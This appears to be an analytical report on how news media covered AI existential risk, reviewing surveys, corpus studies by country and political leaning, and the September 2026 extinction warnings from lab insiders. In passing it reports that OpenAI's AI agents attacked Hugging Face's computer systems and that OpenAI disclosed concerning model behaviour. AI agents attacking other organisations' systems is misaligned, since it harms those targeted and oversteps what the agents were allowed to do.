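Reading about existential risk made people slightly more worried about it. If it had also distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, but six of the seven changes were increases. The impact rating in Study 2 fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce the fall. A rough calculation from its published p-value puts the true effect there between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result, which the text describes more carefully as no consistent evidence of distraction.

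In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally, which is surprising if they were picturing the end of humanity.

The experiment can't show whether newsrooms shift their attention, because Hoes and Gilardi, not newspaper editors, chose the headlines. A reporter who spends the day on the extinction statement isn't investigating a biased hiring program, so readers may care about bias as much as before but read less about it. The main comparison was also with people who saw no headlines, not with people who saw stories about present harms.

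Testing whether the letters crowded out news about AI's present harms would mean tracking that coverage in the same outlets before and after each letter. The closest evidence is the count by Ryazanov and colleagues, in which mentions of other dangers grew faster than mentions of extinction after ChatGPT's release. That doesn't look like crowding out, although many of those other mentions were vague references to AI's "risks", and total coverage was growing so fast that every topic could gain. Reporting on present harms may still have grown less than it would have without the letters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects institutions, funding and regulation.

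### Surveys by an interested party

The Existential Risk Observatory has also measured how news items affect their audience. It wants them to have an effect, since it describes itself as an advocate for reducing existential threats and considers it imperative to educate the public about AI. In its first study, reported in *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023), 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten groups of 50, each read or watched one item. Before and afterwards, they named the events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century and estimated the probability that AI would do so.

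The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. The share of participants who added AI to their list or moved it higher averaged 40 per cent and ranged from 26 to 64 per cent, depending on the item.

The Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items, several of them about the pause letter's demand. Of those who read an article in The Economist, 52 per cent added AI to their list or moved it up, compared with about 30 per cent for two items from Fox News. The largest rise in the estimated probability of extinction, 11 percentage points, followed Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time calling for AI development to be shut down. One of the smallest, about 4 points, followed another Time article, co-written by the Observatory's Otto Barten. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

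Neither study had a control group. Participants who had just read that AI may cause human extinction, and were then asked again what may cause it, could easily guess the expected answer. Hoes and Gilardi's control group never saw a headline and answered only once, so the much smaller effects they found are more trustworthy, although the effects may also be smaller because headlines persuade less than whole articles. The Observatory did not check whether the effects it found lasted. It recruited through Prolific, a paid survey site, and a commenter on its first report warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated. Hoes and Gilardi used the same site but balanced their samples by ideology and gender.

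More awareness of existential risk may not lead to political action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

The Observatory's most useful figures come from the question it asks before showing anyone an item. They are the share of Americans who name AI, unprompted, among three possible causes of human extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the series so far:

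| Survey | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The Observatory calls this a rough measure and doesn't consider the 34 per cent very meaningful by itself. The April 2023 survey followed both ChatGPT's release and the pause letter, so the first increase can't be attributed to either alone. Hinton's departure, the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit all happened between the second and third surveys. Over that year the share rose by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance in samples of about 300.

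## How much catastrophic risk is reported, by country and political leaning

News articles about the dangers of AI seldom report a risk of extinction. Allaham and colleagues collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release and both open letters of 2023. Of the articles about AI's harms, 7.24 per cent, or about 1,180, reported an existential harm. That is nearly four times as many as reported environmental damage but less than a third as many as reported economic harm such as lost jobs.

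### Where existential risk ranked

GPT-4o did most of the reading, in three steps. It first classified 32,439 of the 42,853 articles as describing an effect of an AI system, good or bad. It then summarised each negative effect in a sentence, and finally gave each sentence one label from a fixed list.

Allaham and colleagues based that list on a scheme that other researchers had drawn from eight government and 16 company policies on AI. The scheme had no label for existential risk. Allaham's team added one, along with 15 other labels, after reading 1,060 of the sentences. They then sorted the labels under 12 headings and reported detailed results for the six that GPT-4o recognised well enough.

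| Heading | Includes | Share of articles that report a negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Hate speech, sexual images, help with weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
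| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

An article could count under several headings. Existential risk ranked fifth of the six, but that rank depends heavily on the grouping. Four headings that the researchers left out (technical failures, poor governance, false information and usability) each had more sentences than existential risk, which ranked ninth of all twelve headings by number of sentences. On the other hand, the societal heading combines six labels, while existential risk is only one. In the 1,060 sentences that two people labelled by hand, existential risk came up 38 times and discrimination 37, though GPT-4o later found discrimination in nearly twice as many articles as existential risk. Before any grouping, existential risk was the eighth most common of 30 harms in the hand-labelled sample.

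Allaham and colleagues see little evidence that the press has given in to doomsday talk, and conclude that it pays more attention to harms people can already observe. That seems fair for the 34 months as a whole, but they give no monthly figures, so their average can't show what readers saw in late May 2023, when the extinction statement appeared.

The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent in North America, and lowest in Africa. But British and Irish outlets published 87 per cent of the European articles in the corpus, and Israeli outlets published 92 per cent of the Middle Eastern ones. France contributed 217 articles and Italy 26. The European figure therefore mostly reflects British coverage, and the Bletchley Park summit may have raised it by giving British reporters a local reason to write about extinction.

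The researchers also sorted outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Outlets rated right-biased mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles about AI's harms, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-biased outlets. Left-biased outlets mentioned environmental harm more often, in 2.4 per cent of these articles compared with 0.7 per cent for right-biased outlets. Outlets rated "least biased" mentioned nearly every risk less often than either group.

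Allaham and colleagues did not report a test of whether the gap in existential risk coverage was larger than chance would produce. Some of their regional figures are even weaker evidence. Right-biased outlets in Oceania had the highest existential share of any group, 23.1 per cent, and a societal share of 61.5 per cent. These percentages match three and eight articles out of 13, so the group may have been that small.

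### Six countries and no category for catastrophe

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, narrowed the comparison to the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the same news database, the same dates and almost the same search terms as before, so their results largely cover the same journalism and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. They downloaded 31,252 articles and found 36,793 negative impacts in 12,385 of them.

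This time they took their categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications of AI risk into seven broad domains. GPT-4o again sorted the impacts. On a test set of 300, its labels agreed well with the researchers' own, averaging 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

| Risk domain | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
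|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37% | 37% | 29% | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31% | 38% | 35% | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | 21% | 16% | 20% | 26% | 24% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 20% | 19% | 15% | 14% | 21% | 18% |
| Misinformation | 20% | 18% | 16% | 22% | 15% | 19% |
| Privacy and security | 14% | 15% | 16% | 17% | 19% | 15% |
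| Human-computer interaction | 9% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| Articles that report a negative impact | 7,983 | 2,114 | 1,255 | 561 | 266 | 206 |

The national differences are statistically significant in every row except privacy. American and South African outlets wrote most about economic and environmental harm, while the other four countries' outlets wrote most about misuse. The researchers suggest that South African coverage may reflect the importance of social justice there, and that apartheid's legacy and the conflicts in the Middle East may explain why South Africa and Israel led on discrimination. These explanations are plausible, but the figures for each of these two countries mostly reflect one newspaper. The Daily Maverick published 72 per cent of the South African articles, and The Jerusalem Post published 71 per cent of the Israeli ones.

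None of the seven rows measures catastrophic risk. The repository divides each domain into narrower types of risk, and catastrophe is spread across several of them. AI that pursues its own goals against human interests and AI with dangerous capabilities both come under system safety, while weapons and mass harm come under malicious actors. The invented stories below show where the same news would probably fall in each of the two schemes.

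| Invented story | 27-country study | Six-country study |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist warns that AI will escape control and kill everyone | Existential | System safety |
| A terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus | Content safety | Malicious actors |
| A driverless car brakes for no reason | Technical failures | System safety |
| A fake video of a candidate spreads before an election | Societal | Malicious actors |

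GPT-4o sorted articles into the narrower types, but Allaham and colleagues published totals only for the seven domains. The 20 per cent of American articles in the system safety row therefore include an unknown number about faulty cars and unreliable chatbots. The earlier study found existential risk in 6.7 per cent of North American articles about AI's harms. If GPT-4o classified articles the same way in both studies, roughly a third of the American articles in the system safety row were about extinction or loss of control. The row also excludes the example of the terrorist with the virus, which would be counted under misuse, along with scams and deepfakes.

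The news also emphasised different risks than the research literature did. Among the seven domains, malicious use ranked third in the documents used to build the MIT repository but second in the news. Misinformation ranked last in those documents but was more prominent in the news. Allaham and colleagues think newspapers prefer to cover risks with tangible effects on society.

### Left and right in the United States

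For the American outlets, Allaham and colleagues again used the ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. The table compares the two ends of the scale.

| Risk domain | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36% | 43% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 25% | 36% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 37% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 22% | 21% |

Right-biased outlets wrote more about discrimination, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They complained that ChatGPT's training on Wikipedia could skew its answers against conservatives, and that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and on a facial recognition error that led to the arrest of a woman eight months pregnant. On misuse, right-biased outlets feared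 that the government would "make AI woke", while left-biased outlets feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories about elections.

The left-biased articles on system safety that Allaham and colleagues quote describe weak products, including a ChatGPT whose "crude guardrails" people could easily break. The right-biased ones describe AI that might annihilate humankind or take control of civilisation from it. This fits the 27-country study's finding that existential risk made up a higher share of coverage in right-biased outlets. But the researchers chose the quotations as illustrations and did not count how often each kind appeared. They also found a few left-biased articles about AI advising terrorists on biological weapons, which is another catastrophic risk.

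The contrast between left-biased and right-biased outlets is partly a contrast between online magazines and political blogs. The right-biased group supplied only about 460 articles, and over half came from two conservative commentary sites, Hot Air and NewsBusters. NewsBusters exists to accuse other media of liberal bias, so it writes about AI that prefers liberal sources. More than a third of the left-biased articles came from Mashable, a technology and entertainment site. The contrast doesn't extend to the conservative-leaning business press. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business fall in the right-centre group, which wrote more about socioeconomic and environmental harm than any other group (40 per cent of its articles).

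Earlier research pointed the other way. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2023) analyzed 7,840 articles and found that liberal-leaning American outlets were more averse to AI than conservative-leaning ones. The articles dated from May 2019 to May 2021 and mentioned either "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", according to PsyPost's *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (2023). Both results can be right, because an outlet can dislike AI over biased algorithms and hardly ever mention extinction, while another can be friendly to the industry and report its executives' warnings. Opinion may also have shifted after ChatGPT, and all these figures predate the partisan reactions to the extinction warnings of September 2026.

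### Why North American news is more cautionary

Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues (2025) compared the frames, tone and trends of AI news in 12 countries across the Global North and South. *The Many Morals of AI*, by Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman, describes their study as the only earlier large-scale cross-cultural comparison and cites its finding that North American coverage was relatively negative. Ittefaq and colleagues studied AI news in general, so their result doesn't show how much of the negativity concerned catastrophe.

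Piper and Pearman examined whether North American newspaper coverage expresses particular worry about AI or is more negative on all topics. They collected 48,201 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 that contained "AI" or "artificial intelligence", from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. GPT-4o identified three central topics in each article, and the researchers kept the 8,924 articles for which AI was one of them. For comparison, they drew 1,000 articles per region from the rejected ones, which included false hits such as reports on Air India.

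GPT-4o and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then summarised the moral of each article in one sentence and reduced it to one to three keywords. Human raters found 96 per cent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 per cent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. An article counted as cautionary if at least one keyword was on a list of 13, which included "risk", "safety", "fairness", "privacy" and "trust". The study therefore measures something much broader than catastrophic risk. Nothing on the list refers specifically to extinction, and a positive article about hospital software that patients can trust might count as cautionary.

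North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than other articles to carry a cautionary moral (about 58 per cent against 43 per cent, calculated from the published coefficients). They were also more negative, and negative articles are more likely to carry such a moral. Piper and Pearman used a statistical method called regression to compare articles of the same tone and see how much of the gap remained.

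In a hypothetical example, two newspapers each draw a cautionary moral in 80 per cent of their negative articles and 40 per cent of their positive ones. Half of the first newspaper's articles are negative, compared with a fifth of the second's. The first newspaper therefore draws a cautionary moral in 60 per cent of its articles and the second in 48 per cent. This 12-point gap comes entirely from the first newspaper's larger share of negative articles, so it disappears when a researcher compares only articles with the same tone.

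In the real data, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. The regression also controlled for which model read the article and which of eight prompt versions it received. When Piper and Pearman left out each newspaper in turn, the adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points, so no single newspaper was responsible for it. The odds of a cautionary moral were about five times as high in an article with a negative tone as in one with a positive tone.

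North American negativity seems to extend beyond AI. About 41 per cent of the North American comparison articles were negative, compared with 15 to 25 per cent of those from elsewhere. For articles about AI, the figures were 33 per cent and 13 to 15 per cent. Piper and Pearman conclude that most of the extra caution comes from a general habit of negative reporting rather than heightened concern about AI.

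That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, because of how Piper and Pearman measured tone. Their published prompts had models rate whether an article represents AI positively, negatively or neutrally, not whether the article is gloomy. If North American journalists were unusually worried about AI, they would presumably write more articles that present AI negatively, so adjusting for tone would remove much of the worry that Piper and Pearman were trying to detect. The comparison articles don't fully solve this problem, because the models rated them on the same question, including articles where AI was barely present.

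A better test would rate the tone of each newspaper's reporting on unrelated subjects, such as housing or sport, and use that to adjust the ratings of its AI coverage. Piper and Pearman say that an observational study can't establish causation. The same models also rated both the tone and the moral of each article, so a model that wrongly rated an article as hostile could easily have labeled its moral as a warning too.

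The remaining 5-point gap varied by region. After the adjustment, only Chinese and Indian articles were still clearly less likely than North American ones to have a cautionary moral, while Middle Eastern articles were about as likely to have one. Within North American coverage, tone was most negative for politics, media, entertainment and law, and more positive for healthcare, finance and semiconductors.

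### Percentages that can't be compared

Figures for alarm in AI news between 2022 and 2024 range from 3 to 58 per cent, depending on the measure and the set of articles. In North America, 58 per cent of articles had a cautionary moral. Among American articles about harm, 20 per cent mentioned system safety. The figure from the 27-country study is 7 per cent of articles that report harm, or 3 per cent of all articles.

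Percentages from different studies may not be comparable even when they have the same kind of denominator. Crépel and Cardon's 1.3 per cent for 2015 to 2019 is based only on headlines and includes milder fears about the future, while the 27-country study's 2.8 per cent includes any article that mentions existential risk. The two figures therefore don't show that coverage of extinction doubled. The true increase could be much larger, or there could have been none.

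Ryazanov and colleagues' 17 per cent, for the six months after ChatGPT's release, is not directly comparable with the 7 per cent. It is a share of sentences about danger, and one long report on extinction could supply several of them. The 27-country study also continued for 17 months after their period ended. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to the same part of each article and divide by the same total.

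The results also depend on which model reads the articles. In *The Many Morals of AI*, GPT-4o had about half Gemini's odds of finding a cautionary keyword in the same article. The North American excess appeared with both models, so the regional comparison is more reliable than the 58 per cent figure.

### Chinese, Indian and other non-Western coverage

Newspapers outside the West generally present AI more hopefully. In Piper and Pearman's corpus, the morals of Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern articles were more often about development, prosperity and cooperation, while those of North American articles were more often about scepticism, greed and exploitation. Bárbara Mota found a similar divide in 6,829 articles published between 2010 and 2024 by 12 major newspapers, six in the Global North and six in the Global South. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Weapon, wonder or both* (2026),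 the study helps to show that developing countries place the greatest hopes in AI, especially as a way to depend less on foreign technology.

The rivalry between China and the United States was one of the main themes in Mota's corpus, and newspapers often described it as a race and a matter of national security. Coverage linking AI with politics grew more than sixfold in the two years after ChatGPT's release, driven by disinformation, elections and regulation. A newspaper can therefore write a lot about AI as a danger to the nation without discussing human extinction.

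*Mapping the sociotechnical imaginaries of generative AI* found that British and American newspapers focused on risks such as job losses, while Chinese and Indian newspapers had a different emphasis. The Reuters Institute cites *AI anxiety*, a study of nine British, Chinese and Indian newspapers by Wang, Downey and Yang, as evidence that national politics shapes AI coverage. *Representations of AI in Pakistani Newspapers* found that columns in three English-language dailies from January 2023 to January 2024 ranged from optimistic to cautious. Their most common frame was AI's risks and rewards, followed by its role in education.

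These findings all concern AI news in general. For existential risk, the clearest non-Western figures are the regional ones from the 27-country study, which includes only outlets that publish in English. India, which has a large English-language press, supplied 4,957 articles to that corpus, while China supplied 549. In Piper and Pearman's study, "China" consists of China Daily, a state-run newspaper for foreign readers, and the South China Morning Post, which is based in Hong Kong. Most people in mainland China read neither, so these articles are poor evidence of how often Chinese readers come across warnings about AI.

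Leaving out other languages may also make countries look more alike than they are. English-language newspapers in Lagos, Delhi and Sydney can all print the same agency report on the extinction statement. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the industry's influence and shared journalistic habits may explain why the ranking of risks varies so little between regions, and shared agency reports could have the same effect. Hindi or Chinese-language newspapers might write more or less about catastrophic risk than English-language newspapers in the same country, but neither Allaham and colleagues' studies nor Piper and Pearman's can show which.

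Researchers have studied newspapers in other languages, but often not to measure how much they report catastrophic risk. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) lists work on how five Spanish newspapers covered ChatGPT's launch, and on how the press in eight European countries covered digital technology in the workplace. The University of Manchester reported nuclear comparisons in a Dutch and a Brazilian newspaper, which are more relevant to catastrophic risk but don't show what share of the coverage was about it. The 27-country study can't supply that share for Brazil because it includes no Latin American outlets.

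More recent coverage also appears mostly positive. The media analysis company Carma rated 57 per cent of 12,000 articles published in 2025 by 500 outlets as positive. *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*, from Middle East AI News, describes European coverage as wary and coverage in the Middle East and North Africa as presenting AI as an opportunity for development. That seems to conflict with the 27-country study, in which the Middle East tied with Europe for the highest share of existential risk. But nearly all of that study's Middle Eastern articles were Israeli, while Piper and Pearman's Middle Eastern articles came from two newspapers in the United Arab Emirates and the Qatar-based Al Jazeera.

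## 2024 to 2026: who is quoted, and the extinction warnings of September 2026

Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of New York Times articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The articles were about AI in general, so the figure doesn't show who is quoted in stories about catastrophic risk.

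Barakat also counted everyone the articles mentioned, quoted or not. Of these, 61 per cent worked in commercial technology and 3.5 per cent for civil society organisations, so people from the industry were a larger share of those quoted than of those mentioned. If everyone quoted was also counted as mentioned, a person mentioned from the industry was about 30 per cent more likely to be quoted than a person mentioned from outside it.

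The 67 per cent is twice the share that industry supplied in the British press in 2018, but the two studies differ in country, outlets and period, and Barakat's is documented in much less detail. Her article omits the number of articles and people counted, the codebook and any test of agreement between coders. Even if she had counted only 100 quoted people, chance would probably have moved the share by no more than about 9 points, leaving industry with a majority. The selection of articles is a bigger problem. One article, on the dismissal of a lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social network, against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, was hardly about AI. Including general stories about technology companies will tend to raise the industry's share of the people counted.

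Barakat works at The Maybe, a public-interest firm concerned with the politics of technology, and her article ends by offering to discuss how the media could diversify their sources. That is a good reason to want the missing numbers, but not to dismiss the result, which fits what Vicsek and colleagues found in three American newspapers before ChatGPT.

She also read the quotations themselves and found that when reporters wanted an "expert" to explain what a system could do, they usually chose an industry insider. People from universities and civil society appeared less often, and typically as sceptics or contrarians, whatever the substance of their remarks. One article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert", while people inside companies were simply experts. Another attributed a warning about regulation to "civil society groups and academics" without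 naming any.

Some of her other complaints are weaker. The articles used "chatbot" 180 times and "large language models" and "natural language processing" fewer than 20 times. Barakat argues that such obscure language helps companies keep their power, but "chatbot" is the least obscure of the three terms for most newspaper readers.

Critics were still making similar complaints in July 2026, when Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* reported that media critics and researchers thought company announcements, platform algorithms and the pressure to publish quickly shaped much AI news. The journalist Charlie Warzel suggested that a healthy press should concentrate on what AI can do now and leave future hypotheticals alone. An editor who followed that advice strictly could print almost nothing about extinction. Two months later, people inside the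 laboratories warned of extinction, and editors could report those warnings as a current event.

### Warnings from inside the laboratories

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

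Coxon's argument was narrower than the slogan. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate in the face of competitive pressure, not fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

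A few hours before Coxon expressed doubts, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), which summarises a CNN report. Clark added that he wasn't sure.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), was more certain. He wrote the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

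Coverage extended well beyond the English-language press. Huxiu's *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Several AI researchers warn that AI may bring a risk of extinction", counted seven insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind who had issued such warnings within four days. They included Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced models. Huxiu also reported that Coxon criticised his two former employers for different reasons. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the scale of the danger, and that Anthropic understood it but raced anyway because it expected others to be less responsible.

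Over the following weekend, the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for slower AI development, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing a slowdown across the leading companies, PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) reported. He also wanted outside audits and coordinated international rules, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

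President Donald Trump replied on Monday 14 September in posts on his network, Truth Social. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the world or that robots would march into American cities. AFP reported that he compared these fears to warnings about climate change, which he has also dismissed (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

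Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their companies. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already portrayed the alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden administration officials. The week before, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the latest warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI.

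### Who appeared on television

Savannah Guthrie, co-host of NBC's *Today* programme, opened that Monday's show with the words "Doomsday warning!" Her guest, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic, said people should be "extremely worried". He described a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. These details come from a hostile Fox News column, *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), which picked the exchange to argue that the networks were spreading panic.

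The American networks ABC, CBS and NBC all led their news that evening with the warnings, according to Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, an article for the conservative site NewsBusters. But CBS told the story differently. Bonilla accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears" and praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves.

ABC's opening is the best documented of the three. David Muir began with Trump's rejection of the "new and dire warnings", then said that three leading AI rivals now agreed it was time to slow down. (Fox dates the broadcast to 15 September, but it probably aired on the 14th, because Bonilla's article about that evening's newscasts went online at 1.11 a.m. on the 15th.) Muir also said that "a former AI researcher" had warned of a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans in a decade.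 That estimate matches the one given by Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. If Muir meant Coxon, he attributed a senior employee's estimate to someone who had left.

PBS NewsHour had covered the story on 9 September in PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), and returned to it twice in the next eight days. Coxon appeared on the programme in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026), broadcast as OpenAI disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. By then he had compared AI's development to *The Terminator* in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026). He had also told the BBC that failure to slow down soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,'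 ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). CBS News' *AI risks* (2026) featured a wider range of guests two weeks later.

| Date in September | Broadcaster or programme | Guests who can be named |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | PBS NewsHour | Amrith Ramkumar, reporter at The Wall Street Journal |
| By 11 | CBS News | Jacob Coxon |
| 13 | BBC, Laura Kuenssberg's Sunday programme | Jacob Coxon |
| 14 | NBC, *Today* | Josh Tyrangiel, journalist at The Atlantic |
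| 14 | PBS NewsHour | Stephen Witt, journalist and author |
| 17 | PBS NewsHour | Jacob Coxon |
| By 24 | Fox News | Jacob Coxon |
| 27 | CBS, *Sunday Morning* | Daniel Kokotajlo, Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Turner and Andrew Ng |

Coxon, one of eight people in the table, made four of the eleven appearances and featured in half of the broadcasts. Three of the others are journalists, whom other reporters interviewed about what people in the laboratories believed. The remaining four all appeared on CBS's *Sunday Morning*. Each had worked on AI at OpenAI or Google, but their views on the risk differ. Kokotajlo and Hinton are among the best-known people warning of catastrophe, while Ng has long been a sceptic.

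The table includes only broadcasts with a public description, so it isn't a representative sample and can't show how often the networks interviewed anyone else. It omits the evening newscasts because a presenter's opening doesn't show whom the report went on to quote. It does suggest that CBS, which spoke to Coxon early and later featured a prominent sceptic, covered the warnings at least as fully as its rivals.

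One evening's broadcast is not good evidence about a whole network, and NewsBusters went from praising CBS to criticising it within about two weeks. On 30 September its article *We Are DOOMED* (Houck, 2026) grouped CBS with ABC in the headline and accused both networks of melting down because a White House summit on AI had produced no government regulations.

### When an industry source attacks the industry

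Researchers count industry sources mainly because people who sell a technology have reason to praise it, but Coxon did the opposite. His resignation also immediately removed him from the industry category, as Hinton's had in 2023, though it didn't change what he knew or thought.

His finances don't settle the matter either. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. But he still owned equity in OpenAI, a company he was accusing of recklessness. Those shares could lose value if his warning led to strict regulation, or gain value if it convinced investors that OpenAI was close to building something immensely powerful.

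That ambiguity is greater for people who stay. A laboratory employee who warns of extinction can hurt the company by frightening customers and inviting regulation. The warning can also help the company by advertising how powerful its products are, or by encouraging rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, which critics call regulatory capture. Amodei's proposal for outside audits could fit that description, since a large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one. An industry-wide slowdown is harder to explain this way, because it would also delay Anthropic's own products.

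Coding views separately from employers helps, but September's sources test that method too.

| Speaker | Employer | Industry critic? | Risk sceptic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, until 8 September | Yes | No |
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | Partly: says it has no plan, but is trying its best | No |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Unclear: wants all the leading companies to slow down | No |
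| Heidy Khlaaf | AI Now Institute | Yes | Yes, about extinction |
| Donald Trump | US government | Yes, of the companies' warnings | Yes |

Khlaaf and Trump, in the last two rows, both reject the prediction of extinction and object to what AI companies say, so a codebook with only these columns would group them together. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of AI companies. She calls claims of extinction unsubstantiated and wants companies to follow the established methods that engineers use to assess risk. Trump calls the same claims a hoax and wants almost no new rules. To separate them, the codebook would need another column for what the speaker wants governments to do.

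Barakat found that in early 2024 insiders explained what AI could do and outsiders questioned the industry's promises. In September 2026 some outsiders were still sceptical, but they now doubted insiders' warnings and urged calm. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) compared the views of laboratory staff with those of security specialists, who argued that the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

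A high share of industry sources would therefore mean something different in coverage of September 2026 than in a corpus full of product launches, because half the people quoted could have wanted the industry to slow down. It would still mean that people trained in a few laboratories had chosen the subject, which was Barakat's main objection.

### Panic, marketing or news?

The accusation of panic came mainly from the right and predated Coxon's resignation. By February, Howard Kurtz, a media analyst at Fox News, had described the media as "freaking out" over AI. In September, Fox News accused the networks of preferring forecasts to facts and compared Muir's opening to a disaster film. The Reuters Institute noted a related complaint from the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who uses the term "AI panic" for journalism that puts possible extinction ahead of problems such as discrimination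 and energy use.

Guthrie's "Doomsday warning!" supports the complaint about tone. Muir's script is a weaker example, because it began with the president's denial and nearly everything in it reported what the president, the companies or a researcher had said. The preference for facts over forecasts would also rule out broadcasting hurricane warnings, although hurricane forecasters have a record that reporters can check, and nobody has one for predicting human extinction.

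Bonilla went further and suggested that the "Elitist Media" had launched a campaign to help the AI industry capture its regulators. The left-leaning technology writer Karl Bode also thought the industry benefited. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) argued that the industry had persuaded the press to repeat doomsday talk that exaggerated its software's abilities and prepared the way for protectionist laws. He thought the talk also separated executives from the consequences of their choices and distracted the public from the weakness of American regulators. In France, Prévost (2026) described both a journalistic failure and a "media panic" that had delighted the industry, in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI will kill us all"), written for the media-criticism site Arrêt sur images.

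Bode's most useful criticism is that reporters didn't make Coxon prove his case. He writes that Coxon had "zero evidence", had worked at Anthropic for only four months and spoke out after making "a small fortune". He singles out The New York Times for presenting the resignation as a whistleblower's "rebellion" that would "change everything". He also objects that Coxon, on Fox News, praised Trump as a possible dealmaker with China and agreed with him that global warming doomsday scenarios were overplayed.

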